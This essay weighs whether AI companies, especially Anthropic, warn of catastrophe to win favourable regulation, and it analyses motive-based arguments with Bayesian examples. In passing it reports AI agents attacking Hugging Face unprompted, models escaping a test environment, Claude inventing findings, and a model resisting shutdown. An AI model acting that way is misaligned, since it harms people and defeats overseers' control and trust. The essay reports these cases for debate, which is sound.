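In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the report in *Fortune*, described this as covert influence by an organization with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The worry was that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on distant dangers and neglect current ones.

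Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon ran its program independently. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the fellows answer to the offices that host them.

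These replies don't remove the concern. A donor who pays to train congressional staff doesn't need to give them instructions if the program attracts people who already share the donor's worries. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so a fellow who understands AI can have a lot of influence over a bill. But influence is not the same as capture by an AI company. The Examiner notes that effective altruists, like national security hawks, tend to favor limits on exporting chips to China. Amodei wants such limits too, while Altman has argued that American companies are not short of chips.

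The AI industry also paid for fellows. Two months after its first report, *Politico* found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If outside money is a reason to distrust fellows, it is a stronger reason in this case, because these companies had a more direct financial interest in the resulting laws than Moskovitz did.

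### Who pays the critics

By the same test, the libertarian critics also have large interests. Andreessen Horowitz has start-ups to protect from safety rules, and it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that began with about $100 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy committed $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Meta funds its own political committees. Nvidia would lose sales if its customers trained fewer models or if Washington tightened controls on chip exports. Google has listed the R Street Institute among the groups it supports, although R Street's argument about fixed costs is sound regardless of who funds it.

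Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. He is the only one of the three who says he isn't worried, and the only one running an AI company, which Alexander values at $3 billion. LeCun dismissed the danger long before he founded the company, but he worked for Meta for much of that time. Anyone who credits Amodei for his statements from 2013 should also credit LeCun for his consistency.

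Progressive researchers depend much less on companies that build AI, but they have wealthy patrons too. Timnit Gebru started DAIR in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including the MacArthur and Ford foundations and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The AI Now Institute had early support from Google and Microsoft but later relied on foundations. In October 2025, ten foundations led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network promised $500 million over five years for work on AI that serves people. The pledge also covers education and the arts, so only part of it will pay for criticism of the industry.

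Some of those patrons also made their money in technology. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of the Economic Security Project, also co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz. Foundations like these have no obvious way to profit from a law against biased hiring software, but their grants reward researchers for finding the kinds of harm they want to reduce, much as Coefficient's grants reward researchers for studying extinction. Authors on both sides also have books to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* competes for readers with Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*.

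## Anthropic as the main target of the charge

Anthropic is easier to accuse of using fear to win regulation than Meta or OpenAI. Meta has mostly denied the danger and opposed the laws, and OpenAI has asked for such different rules over the years that critics must specify which request they mean. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in a dispute about safety, and the company sells some of the most capable models in the world while asking governments for binding rules on such models. The charge would be weaker if any one of these facts were missing. Critics could not say that Anthropic's warnings help sell its models if it were a charity with none to sell, or that it wants rules to hold back its rivals if it had never asked for any.

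Anthropic also says that its reputation for safety is useful. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that he tries to spread good practices by asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the policy. Critics who say that caution helps Anthropic hire people are therefore describing its stated strategy, but they disagree with Amodei about whether anyone outside the company benefits from it.

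### Sacks, Clark and LeCun

Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration became public in October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder who then headed the company's policy work, published an essay about fear. He compared people thinking about AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. But people who turn on the light and look at AI, Clark wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

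Amodei answered a week later. He pointed to the exemption for smaller companies in SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is a good answer. The point about customers is weaker, because the capture claim is about start-ups that train their own models, not those that build apps on Claude and don't compete with it.

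The next month Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about thirty organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The report prompted Yann LeCun's complaint about dubious studies. It was odd advertising, because Anthropic said that only a few of the intrusions had succeeded and that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. But skeptics reasonably complained that the company had published few technical details that outside investigators could check.

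### From disclosure to a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic now wanted much stronger laws. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the danger was too vague for detailed legislation. He had learned from the company's own voluntary safety policy that requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the work of complying with a fixed list, while some of the biggest risks are missing from it. Anthropic therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that mostly make developers disclose their safety plans. Then Claude Mythos Preview showed that models could threaten banks and infrastructure, and he decided that disclosure was no longer enough. His account doesn't fully match the record, since he had already asked the Senate for compulsory tests in July 2023.

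Amodei compares AI models to airplanes, as he did in 2023. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's legislative framework, which would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Independent evaluators would review the developer's work on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The government could block or deter the release of a dangerous model. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

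Anthropic was asking for this power in the same month that the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of the company's models offline. Anthropic wanted the law to limit the power, including by protecting against political favoritism.

The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* likens regulatory capture to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process too costly for generic drug makers. The comparison doesn't fit Anthropic's plan, because the framework doesn't require small developers to pass the tests. Among Anthropic's rivals, a large developer of open-weight models would have the strongest grievance, because it would find the tests harder to pass.

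### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and said that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views within five days. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

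Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated." The timing gave him some grounds, because Amodei published a detailed plan four days later. But Anthropic had been moving toward this position for months. By June its research institute had called for a slowdown, and the phrase "pacing the frontier" came from an open letter that AI company employees wrote in July.

Coxon's criticism is harder to explain as a stunt. He called Anthropic irresponsible seven weeks before it published its prospectus, and Hubinger's reply made the company look worse. If Anthropic had wanted to stage a frightening resignation, it could have found someone to warn about AI while praising the company's caution.

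### Whether the companies need permission

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two main reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. He wrote that using the weak models of that time to study how AI might go wrong was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

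Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

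According to Constantin, Sacks replied that the easiest way for the companies to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it." Sacks also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, and questioned the independence of METR, an evaluator that Amodei had named. The headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) put the argument more bluntly, saying that the companies didn't need Washington's permission.

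Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defense. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to prevent unsafe structures.

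*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had argued that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Sacks was therefore telling the companies to make an agreement that may be illegal without the exemption he opposed.

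His suspicion of a cartel is still reasonable. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which is also what members of a cartel want. Congress could reduce the danger by allowing agreements about testing and timing but not about prices or customers. It could also set the pace by statute, in which case companies would need no exemption, because obeying the same law is not conspiracy.

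### A draft bill that angered both sides

By October Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill on Capitol Hill, and *Politico* published it on the 16th. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

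Anthropic's draft bill infuriated people who worry about catastrophe. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and be paid by the developers they inspected. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome inspection at the lowest price. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

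The draft also fell short of what Anthropic had proposed in June. In his essay that month, Amodei had called for evaluation by a government agency or by private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Anthropic had also said that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's framework. The draft would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI and, according to Hashim, would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In Anthropic's defense, it did say in the June framework that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach, and it asked for safeguards against abuse of the blocking power.

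Sacks attacked the same draft as too broad. It would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," he wrote in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, which more companies will cross as computing gets cheaper. Both complaints could be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still require too little of them. But if Congress kept the June framework's revenue and spending tests, a start-up could cross the compute threshold and still have no obligations.

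Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's June ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He admitted the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this response unsatisfactory because lawmakers could use even a partial draft as their template.

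On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the legislative text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If that is true, the draft is poor evidence of a scheme by Amodei, and legislators have reason to judge the company by the bills it circulates rather than by his essays.

The draft is bad evidence for the libertarian version of the capture claim. It would have made OpenAI's and Google's models harder to block as well as Anthropic's, and it put few obstacles in the way of newcomers. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote it to protect itself from a government that had already punished it. That motive is self-interested, but it fits the progressive version of the claim, in which a company wants weak rules for itself.

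### A speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, went further than the draft. Amodei still rejected a pause, but he proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier.

The newsletter essay *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he wants for everyone. A critic can say that the company is giving up little. Amodei can answer that a company that waited three months alone would lose its lead to less careful competitors, which is why he wants a law. Both arguments are plausible, but a longer voluntary wait would be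 better evidence of sincerity than another essay.

Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, but the politics had changed since September. Parekh points out in a second essay that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so an executive who asks for strict rules is now more likely to be bound by them. Parekh describes the plan's approach to state law as "a federal floor, not a ceiling." If that is right, states could pass stricter rules than Congress, which the October draft would have prevented.

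### Who would bear the cost

| Proposal | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and outside evaluators | A modest cost at first, since it already publishes risk reports and hosts evaluators | A larger change for big companies that do less of this |
| Government power to block a model | Could cost it months of sales | The same for other large developers, and harder for those that release open weights |
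| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Costs most when Anthropic is ahead | Slows other leading companies too, while any exempt rival catches up |
| Security rules and reports of distillation | Pays for security, but gets help against companies that copy its models | Burdens developers with weak security or that learn from others' models |
| Exemption for smaller developers | Gives it no relief | Helps start-ups compete with it |
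| Tighter controls on chip exports | Weakens its Chinese competitors | Hurts Chinese developers and chipmakers |

The export controls and the measures against distillation favor Anthropic most clearly, but neither would stop an American start-up from training its own model.

The waiting period is the hardest to judge. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and each company needs six months to get from one model to the next. If both must also wait three months, Anthropic is still two months ahead, but that lead is now a smaller share of the time between models. An exempt rival gains three months on both of them with each model. The wait would therefore reduce the advantage of being first, though it would also protect Anthropic from being overtaken by an equally large company that took fewer precautions.

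### The evidence for the charge

- Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. Karpf wrote in September that it was winning the race while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader gains from rules that freeze the order of the companies. But it loses from rules that restrict only the best models, which Amodei says he prefers, so the lead supplies a motive without showing which rules Anthropic would support.
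- It was about to sell shares. By the end of November the shares were trading, and on the morning that Part 2 appeared they rose about 8 percent to $98.85, by Parekh's account. This is the best single piece of market evidence for the hype claim. It is still weak, because Anthropic disclosed its encryption research the same day, and investors may have been relieved that the delay to its next model was only six weeks.
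- It spends money on politics. After giving $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its June proposals. The spending shows that the company wants a law. Whether the law would serve the public depends on its terms, and the industry's campaign against state regulation started with about five times as much money.
- It wants help with coordination. This is the request that most resembles a cartel's, and it deserves the closest scrutiny. Amodei's September essay did not specify how far any relief from antitrust law should go.

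### The evidence against it

- Anthropic has supported laws that bind it, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. These are weak evidence on their own, because the company already did much of what they require. The power to block a model is better evidence. Anthropic asked for one in June and again in November, although officials had shown in between what it could cost.
- It gave up military business. In February 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI soon signed an agreement of its own. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, although a court in California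 had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. A company that cared only about sales would probably have given in. But the quarrel was not about extinction, and it won Anthropic some customers too. Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps within days.
- The withdrawal of its two best models in June cost it 18 days of sales. It didn't choose this loss, so the episode says little about its sincerity. It does show that Anthropic had not captured the officials in charge.
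- Amodei expressed similar worries before he had a company. Besides the conversation of 2013, he helped write a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, while he worked at Google. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that lets it work faster. The worry about machines that pursue the wrong goal is the same, though the paper is much less alarming than his recent essays.

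The evidence for the charge mostly shows that Anthropic had a motive. The evidence against it includes things the company did to its own disadvantage, which should count for more. The October draft is the main exception, because there Anthropic's private request was weaker than its public one.

### Going too fast and asking for too little

Safety advocates make nearly the opposite accusation. They believe the warnings and object that Anthropic is bringing the danger closer. In October Yoshua Bengio urged people who care most about safety to leave the frontier companies, including Anthropic. On this view, even a careful company is taking part in the race, and it attracts researchers who might otherwise refuse to join.

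Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks the influence has been worth it, and that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its lead to stay true to its mission. He also writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." But Anthropic itself would decide when that point had come, and it has loosened such promises before. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that the company had dropped a pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that stopping would not help if its competitors carried on.

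The blogger paddo writes of Coxon and Amodei that "the disagreement was never about the facts." Both think that AI could be catastrophic and that companies are moving too fast. They disagree about whether someone who believes this should keep building AI. Coxon's position has the advantage of simplicity, but his departure left the decisions to those who stayed. Amodei's can justify almost any step that keeps Anthropic in front, so outsiders need a way to check whether being in front achieves what he says it does.

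According to Hashim, Anthropic has argued for years that a leading AI company gains influence in Washington and can use it to press for adequate laws. But in October, Anthropic used that influence to offer Congress a weaker bill than the one two representatives had already introduced.

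## When a speaker's motive counts against an argument

In debates about AI, people often judge whether a claim is true by the speaker's interests. Philosophers have several names for this mistake, but they also recognize cases in which such reasoning is legitimate.

### Origins, interests and Ezekiel Bulver

The genetic fallacy is to accept or reject a claim solely because of where it came from. Samuel Butler could have been right that machines might take over even though he wrote novels, so critics who dismiss the idea just because it resembles science fiction are making this mistake. Accepting the idea solely because Alan Turing, who also raised it, was famous would be the same mistake.

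The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes the circumstantial ad hominem as the charge that self-interest, not good evidence, supports someone's position. In its example, factory owners produce studies showing that their pollution is within the law, and people may reject the studies as self-serving even though they are sound. A reader might similarly dismiss Anthropic's finding that the safeguards of a competing model, GLM-5.3, were easy to get past. That reader would still have to explain why SaferAI, a nonprofit, also found weak safeguards in the previous version.

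A related mistake, called tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), is to reject advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. A neighbor who never exercises may still be right to recommend exercise. People make this mistake when they use "If they believed it, they would stop building it" to show that AI is safe. It is a better argument about whether the executives are sincere. In 1690, John Locke used "ad hominem" for a more respectable kind of argument, pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions." A skeptic can fairly argue in Locke's way that Amodei's beliefs commit him to stopping, but that wouldn't show whether those beliefs are true.

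In *God in the Dock*, C. S. Lewis called another version Bulverism, after an imaginary boy named Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute an opponent and can simply assume the opponent is wrong, then explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis answered that one must show that a man is wrong before explaining why he is wrong.

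A critic of the AI companies commits Bulverism if he explains how talk of extinction helps them sell shares but never says what is wrong with Norbert Wiener's argument about machines that follow instructions too literally. People who fear AI commit it when they say skeptics are too frightened to face the danger. Lewis expected this, since he thought anyone could use the tactic indefinitely.

He also suggested asking people who explain beliefs this way whether all thoughts are tainted or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue. If self-interest taints everyone's views and makes them worthless, the critic's views are worthless too. But an executive's fear of AI may be correct if the taint doesn't make a view untrue.

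### Andrew Ng's letter

In 2023, Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of creating fear of extinction. A year later, he explained such fear more carefully in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch.

Ng lists five incentives to warn of AI catastrophe. Companies can push for rules that burden their competitors, including open-source developers. Entrepreneurs can interest investors, because a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening people is an easy way to get attention. It also lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviors. New rules create customers for businesses that help AI developers comply with them.

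He also describes how people can become more alarmist without planning to. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, gets some praise, and makes a stronger statement next time. Eventually the speaker feels obliged to stay consistent with these earlier statements, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. This is a plausible account of how sincere people could end up serving the industry, since nobody has to lie.

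Ng is careful not to use the letter to condemn anyone. He writes that the motives behind a specific person's actions are hard to guess, so when he argues about a policy, he usually discusses its effects, such as whether it would stifle open source. He also tells readers that he is "strongly pro open source" and says that arguments about substance carry the most weight.

But the letter does take its main point for granted, because its subtitle asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers." By Lewis's rule, Ng needs to have shown elsewhere that the dangers are unrealistic. He refers readers to the previous year's letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, which says that AI is unlikely to cause extinction and that worrying about it is scaring young people away from the field. If so, that is a reason to speak carefully, but it doesn't show that the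 worry is mistaken.

Ng's psychological explanation also applies to people who are not worried. A scientist who calls the danger absurd may get praise from people who agree, then find it hard to back down when the evidence changes. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt and two colleagues, identifies the incentives behind what it calls extreme rhetoric about AI. Incentives can explain why a claim spread, but they don't show that it is false, since true claims can also spread for bad reasons.

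### The longbow and the crossbow

A speaker's motive generally matters more when he is giving testimony than when he is making an argument. Futility Closet's *Making Cases* (2018) quotes Samuel Johnson's paraphrase of a comparison by the scientist Robert Boyle. Boyle likened testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard "though shot by a child."

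The philosopher Scott Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, distinguishes relying on someone's word from assessing their argument. People who rely on a speaker's word need to think he is competent, sincere and fair. A conflict of interest is a good reason to trust him less and to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it doesn't make what he says false. An argument offers reasons that others can examine for themselves, and whether its conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who is speaking.

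Common warnings about AI include both kinds.

| Warning | What it rests on | Does the speaker's interest matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that follows its instructions too literally could do great harm | An argument that anyone can examine | No |
| Nobody can recall open weights, and removing their safeguards is cheap | An argument whose premises outsiders have tested | Hardly |
| A new model is dangerously good at hacking | The company's word, until outsiders can test the model | Yes at first, less after testing |
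| Many AI researchers see a serious chance of extinction | The word of many people, most of them academics | Somewhat, but their skill at forecasting matters more |
| The strongest unreleased models are not safe to release | The word of employees | Yes |
| AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of destroying humanity | Amodei's personal judgment | Yes, unless he shows how he reached it |

Some warnings combine an argument with testimony. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July letter about pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. The signatures are testimony, and a critic may discount them because many signers probably own shares. But investigators can examine the reported escape, and the signers' shares have no bearing on whether it happened.

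People who fear AI also rely on testimony when they cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their testimony is more credible because neither is trying to sell a chatbot. But the Stanford Encyclopedia warns against relying on only some of the authorities when they disagree, and Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, thinks they are wrong. Comparing the three men's arguments is more useful than relying on their credentials.

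The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a paper in which it fears that its pickup trucks might burst into flames but says it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car makers exist. Ford would look ridiculous, as Newport intends, but its customers would be unwise to conclude that the trucks were safe. They would want an engineer to inspect them. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport calls the AI companies "far too weird" to act reasonably. Their weirdness is relevant to his claim that they will not reform themselves, but it couldn't show that superintelligence is a fairy tale.

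### How much to discount a warning

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) use Bayes's rule in *Argument Content and Argument Source* to work out how a source's reliability should affect belief. The rule relies on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above one should raise belief in the claim, a ratio of one should leave it unchanged, and a ratio below one should lower it.

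For a warning, the rule is:

P(danger | warning) = P(danger) × P(warning | danger) ÷ P(warning)

P(warning) is the overall chance of hearing the warning, whether or not there is danger.

This example illustrates the rule with invented numbers, which are not estimates about AI. Someone initially thinks a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. An executive who profits from alarm has an 80 percent chance of warning about the technology if it is dangerous and a 60 percent chance if it is not. For an independent expert, those chances are 60 percent and 10 percent.

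In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous. The executive warns about 80 of the dangerous ones and 540 of the 900 safe ones. Of his 620 warnings, 80 are correct, so a warning from him raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10 percent to about 13 percent. The expert warns about 60 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones. Of those 150 warnings, 60 are correct, so a warning from the expert raises the chance from 10 percent to 40 percent.

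| Who speaks | Probability of the statement if there is danger | Probability if there is none | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who profits from alarm warns | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Independent expert warns | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Executive who would warn just as often either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Executive whose company loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| Investor who profits from fewer rules gives reassurance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8% |
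| Independent expert gives reassurance | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2% |

The interested executive's chances of warning, 0.8 if he finds danger and 0.6 if he doesn't, could describe a man who is honest only some of the time. They would result from a 20 percent chance that he warns if he finds danger and stays silent otherwise, and an 80 percent chance that he follows his interests and warns three times out of four whatever he finds. His warning is weak evidence because he would probably have given it even if he had found no danger.

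A warning can be weak evidence of danger without being evidence of safety. If an executive would give the same warning whatever the facts, it leaves the estimate at 10 percent. The warning would lower the estimate only if he were more likely to warn about a safe technology than a dangerous one. That could happen if companies hid real dangers, as cigarette makers did, and advertised imaginary ones, but a critic would need evidence that AI executives behave this way. Jacob Coxon said that many of them express more fear in private than in public, which suggests that they don't.

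The table also shows that the discount depends on whether the warning helps or hurts the speaker. Scott Alexander thinks warnings hurt the companies. If he is right, executives would seldom give them without a reason, and their warnings deserve nearly as much weight as the expert's. Much of the dispute over the hype claim is therefore about how often a company would warn of a danger that didn't exist.

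People who apply Bayes's rule can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If three executives like the one in the first row warned independently, the estimate would rise to about 21 percent, while three independent experts would raise it to 96 percent. But when executives or worried academics read the same books and talk to one another, their warnings are not independent, and the third may add almost nothing.

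People seem to reason about sources in roughly this way, so their suspicion of an interested witness has some rational basis. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that the strength of an argument's content and the reliability of its source combined by multiplication, as the rule predicts. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem and a Bayesian congruent prior model* reports an experiment in which people were extremely sensitive to whether information about a speaker was relevant.

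### Reassurance from people with something to sell

A critic who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his self-interest must apply the same discount to reassurance from people who would profit from fewer rules. That includes investors in AI start-ups, companies that sell chips and companies that want to release models without passing a test. In the example, the investor's reassurance lowers a listener's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. If the listener also hears the executive's warning, the two statements cancel out and the estimate returns to 10 percent.

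An investor may have a good argument even when he stands to profit from it. When Marc Andreessen gives reasons for thinking that AI will not come to life, other people can judge them without knowing what he owns. His investments matter only for the claims that rest on his word, which deserve less weight.

It would be unfair to treat a financial interest as disqualifying on one side and as a sign of practical experience on the other. Andreessen knows a great deal about start-ups because he invests in them, and Amodei knows a great deal about AI models because his company builds them. The work that makes each man worth listening to also gives him a financial interest in the debate, which is a reason to distrust him.

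### A real danger and a self-serving rule

Whether AI is dangerous and whether Congress should pass a particular law are separate questions that need different evidence. People sometimes overlook this when they learn that a policy would help its sponsor and conclude that the danger is invented.

Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centers would have burdened its smaller competitors, but thieves might still steal a dangerous model from a badly protected data center. Microsoft's competitive advantage is a reason to ask whether a simpler security standard would work as well, but it is not evidence about the risk of theft. Even if that risk is real, licenses may not be the right remedy.

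A company can turn a danger to its advantage without saying anything false. Suppose ten measures would each reduce a risk, and a company campaigns only for the two that cost its rivals more than they cost the company. Everything it says about the risk and those two measures may be true. Its interest affects which measures it leaves out, so its motive is most useful to a legislator as a reason to look for the other eight.

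### When outsiders cannot check

Lewis illustrated Bulverism with a man who believes that he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to work through his accounts, not to examine his psychology. This is sound advice if he hands over the accounts, but if he is asking for a loan and shows only a summary, the lender has good reason to consider how badly he wants the money.

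AI companies often publish only a summary of their evidence, as OpenAI did when it reported GPT-4's abilities and Anthropic did when it reported a Chinese hacking campaign. The public can't check the facts in such cases, which is the strongest argument for considering the speaker's motives.

Aikin accepts that motive can matter even when someone gives an argument. A long technical argument may only look valid, and a speaker who wants a certain result can choose his terms to produce it. New information can also overturn most arguments. For example, young people carrying book bags on a campus are probably students, unless they are wearing visitor badges. Someone who has seen the badges can mislead without lying by mentioning only the bags. An AI company could do the same by publishing one test in which a model resisted being switched off and omitting hundreds in which it did not, or by publishing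 only the hundreds.

A speaker who will not suffer for being wrong may also accept weaker evidence than other people should. Aikin gives the example of someone who gains from a policy whether or not it works. An AI executive deciding whether to build a more powerful model is in a similar position, because he gets a large share of the profits if it goes well, while everyone shares the losses from a catastrophe. His interests may therefore lead him to exaggerate the danger when he asks for a law and to underestimate it when he approves the next training run.

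Even so, Aikin advises people to avoid attacking a speaker's character or motives when they have other evidence. People tend to find such attacks relevant when the target is an opponent and irrelevant when it is an ally. He cites an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology. Those who also saw hostile comments under it became more extreme in the views they already held. Aikin also warns against treating an opponent's personal attacks as proof that the opponent has no better arguments. A person who fears AI could make this mistake about Richard Seymour, who calls the warnings a sales pitch but also argues that language models have no goals of their own.

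The other evidence often has to come from people the company allows to examine its models. When outside researchers test an unreleased model, the public no longer has to rely only on the company's word, but it does have to rely on the researchers' word. An evaluator who hopes for more work from the company also has an interest, so his finding that a model is safe deserves less weight for the same reason as an executive's warning that it is unsafe.
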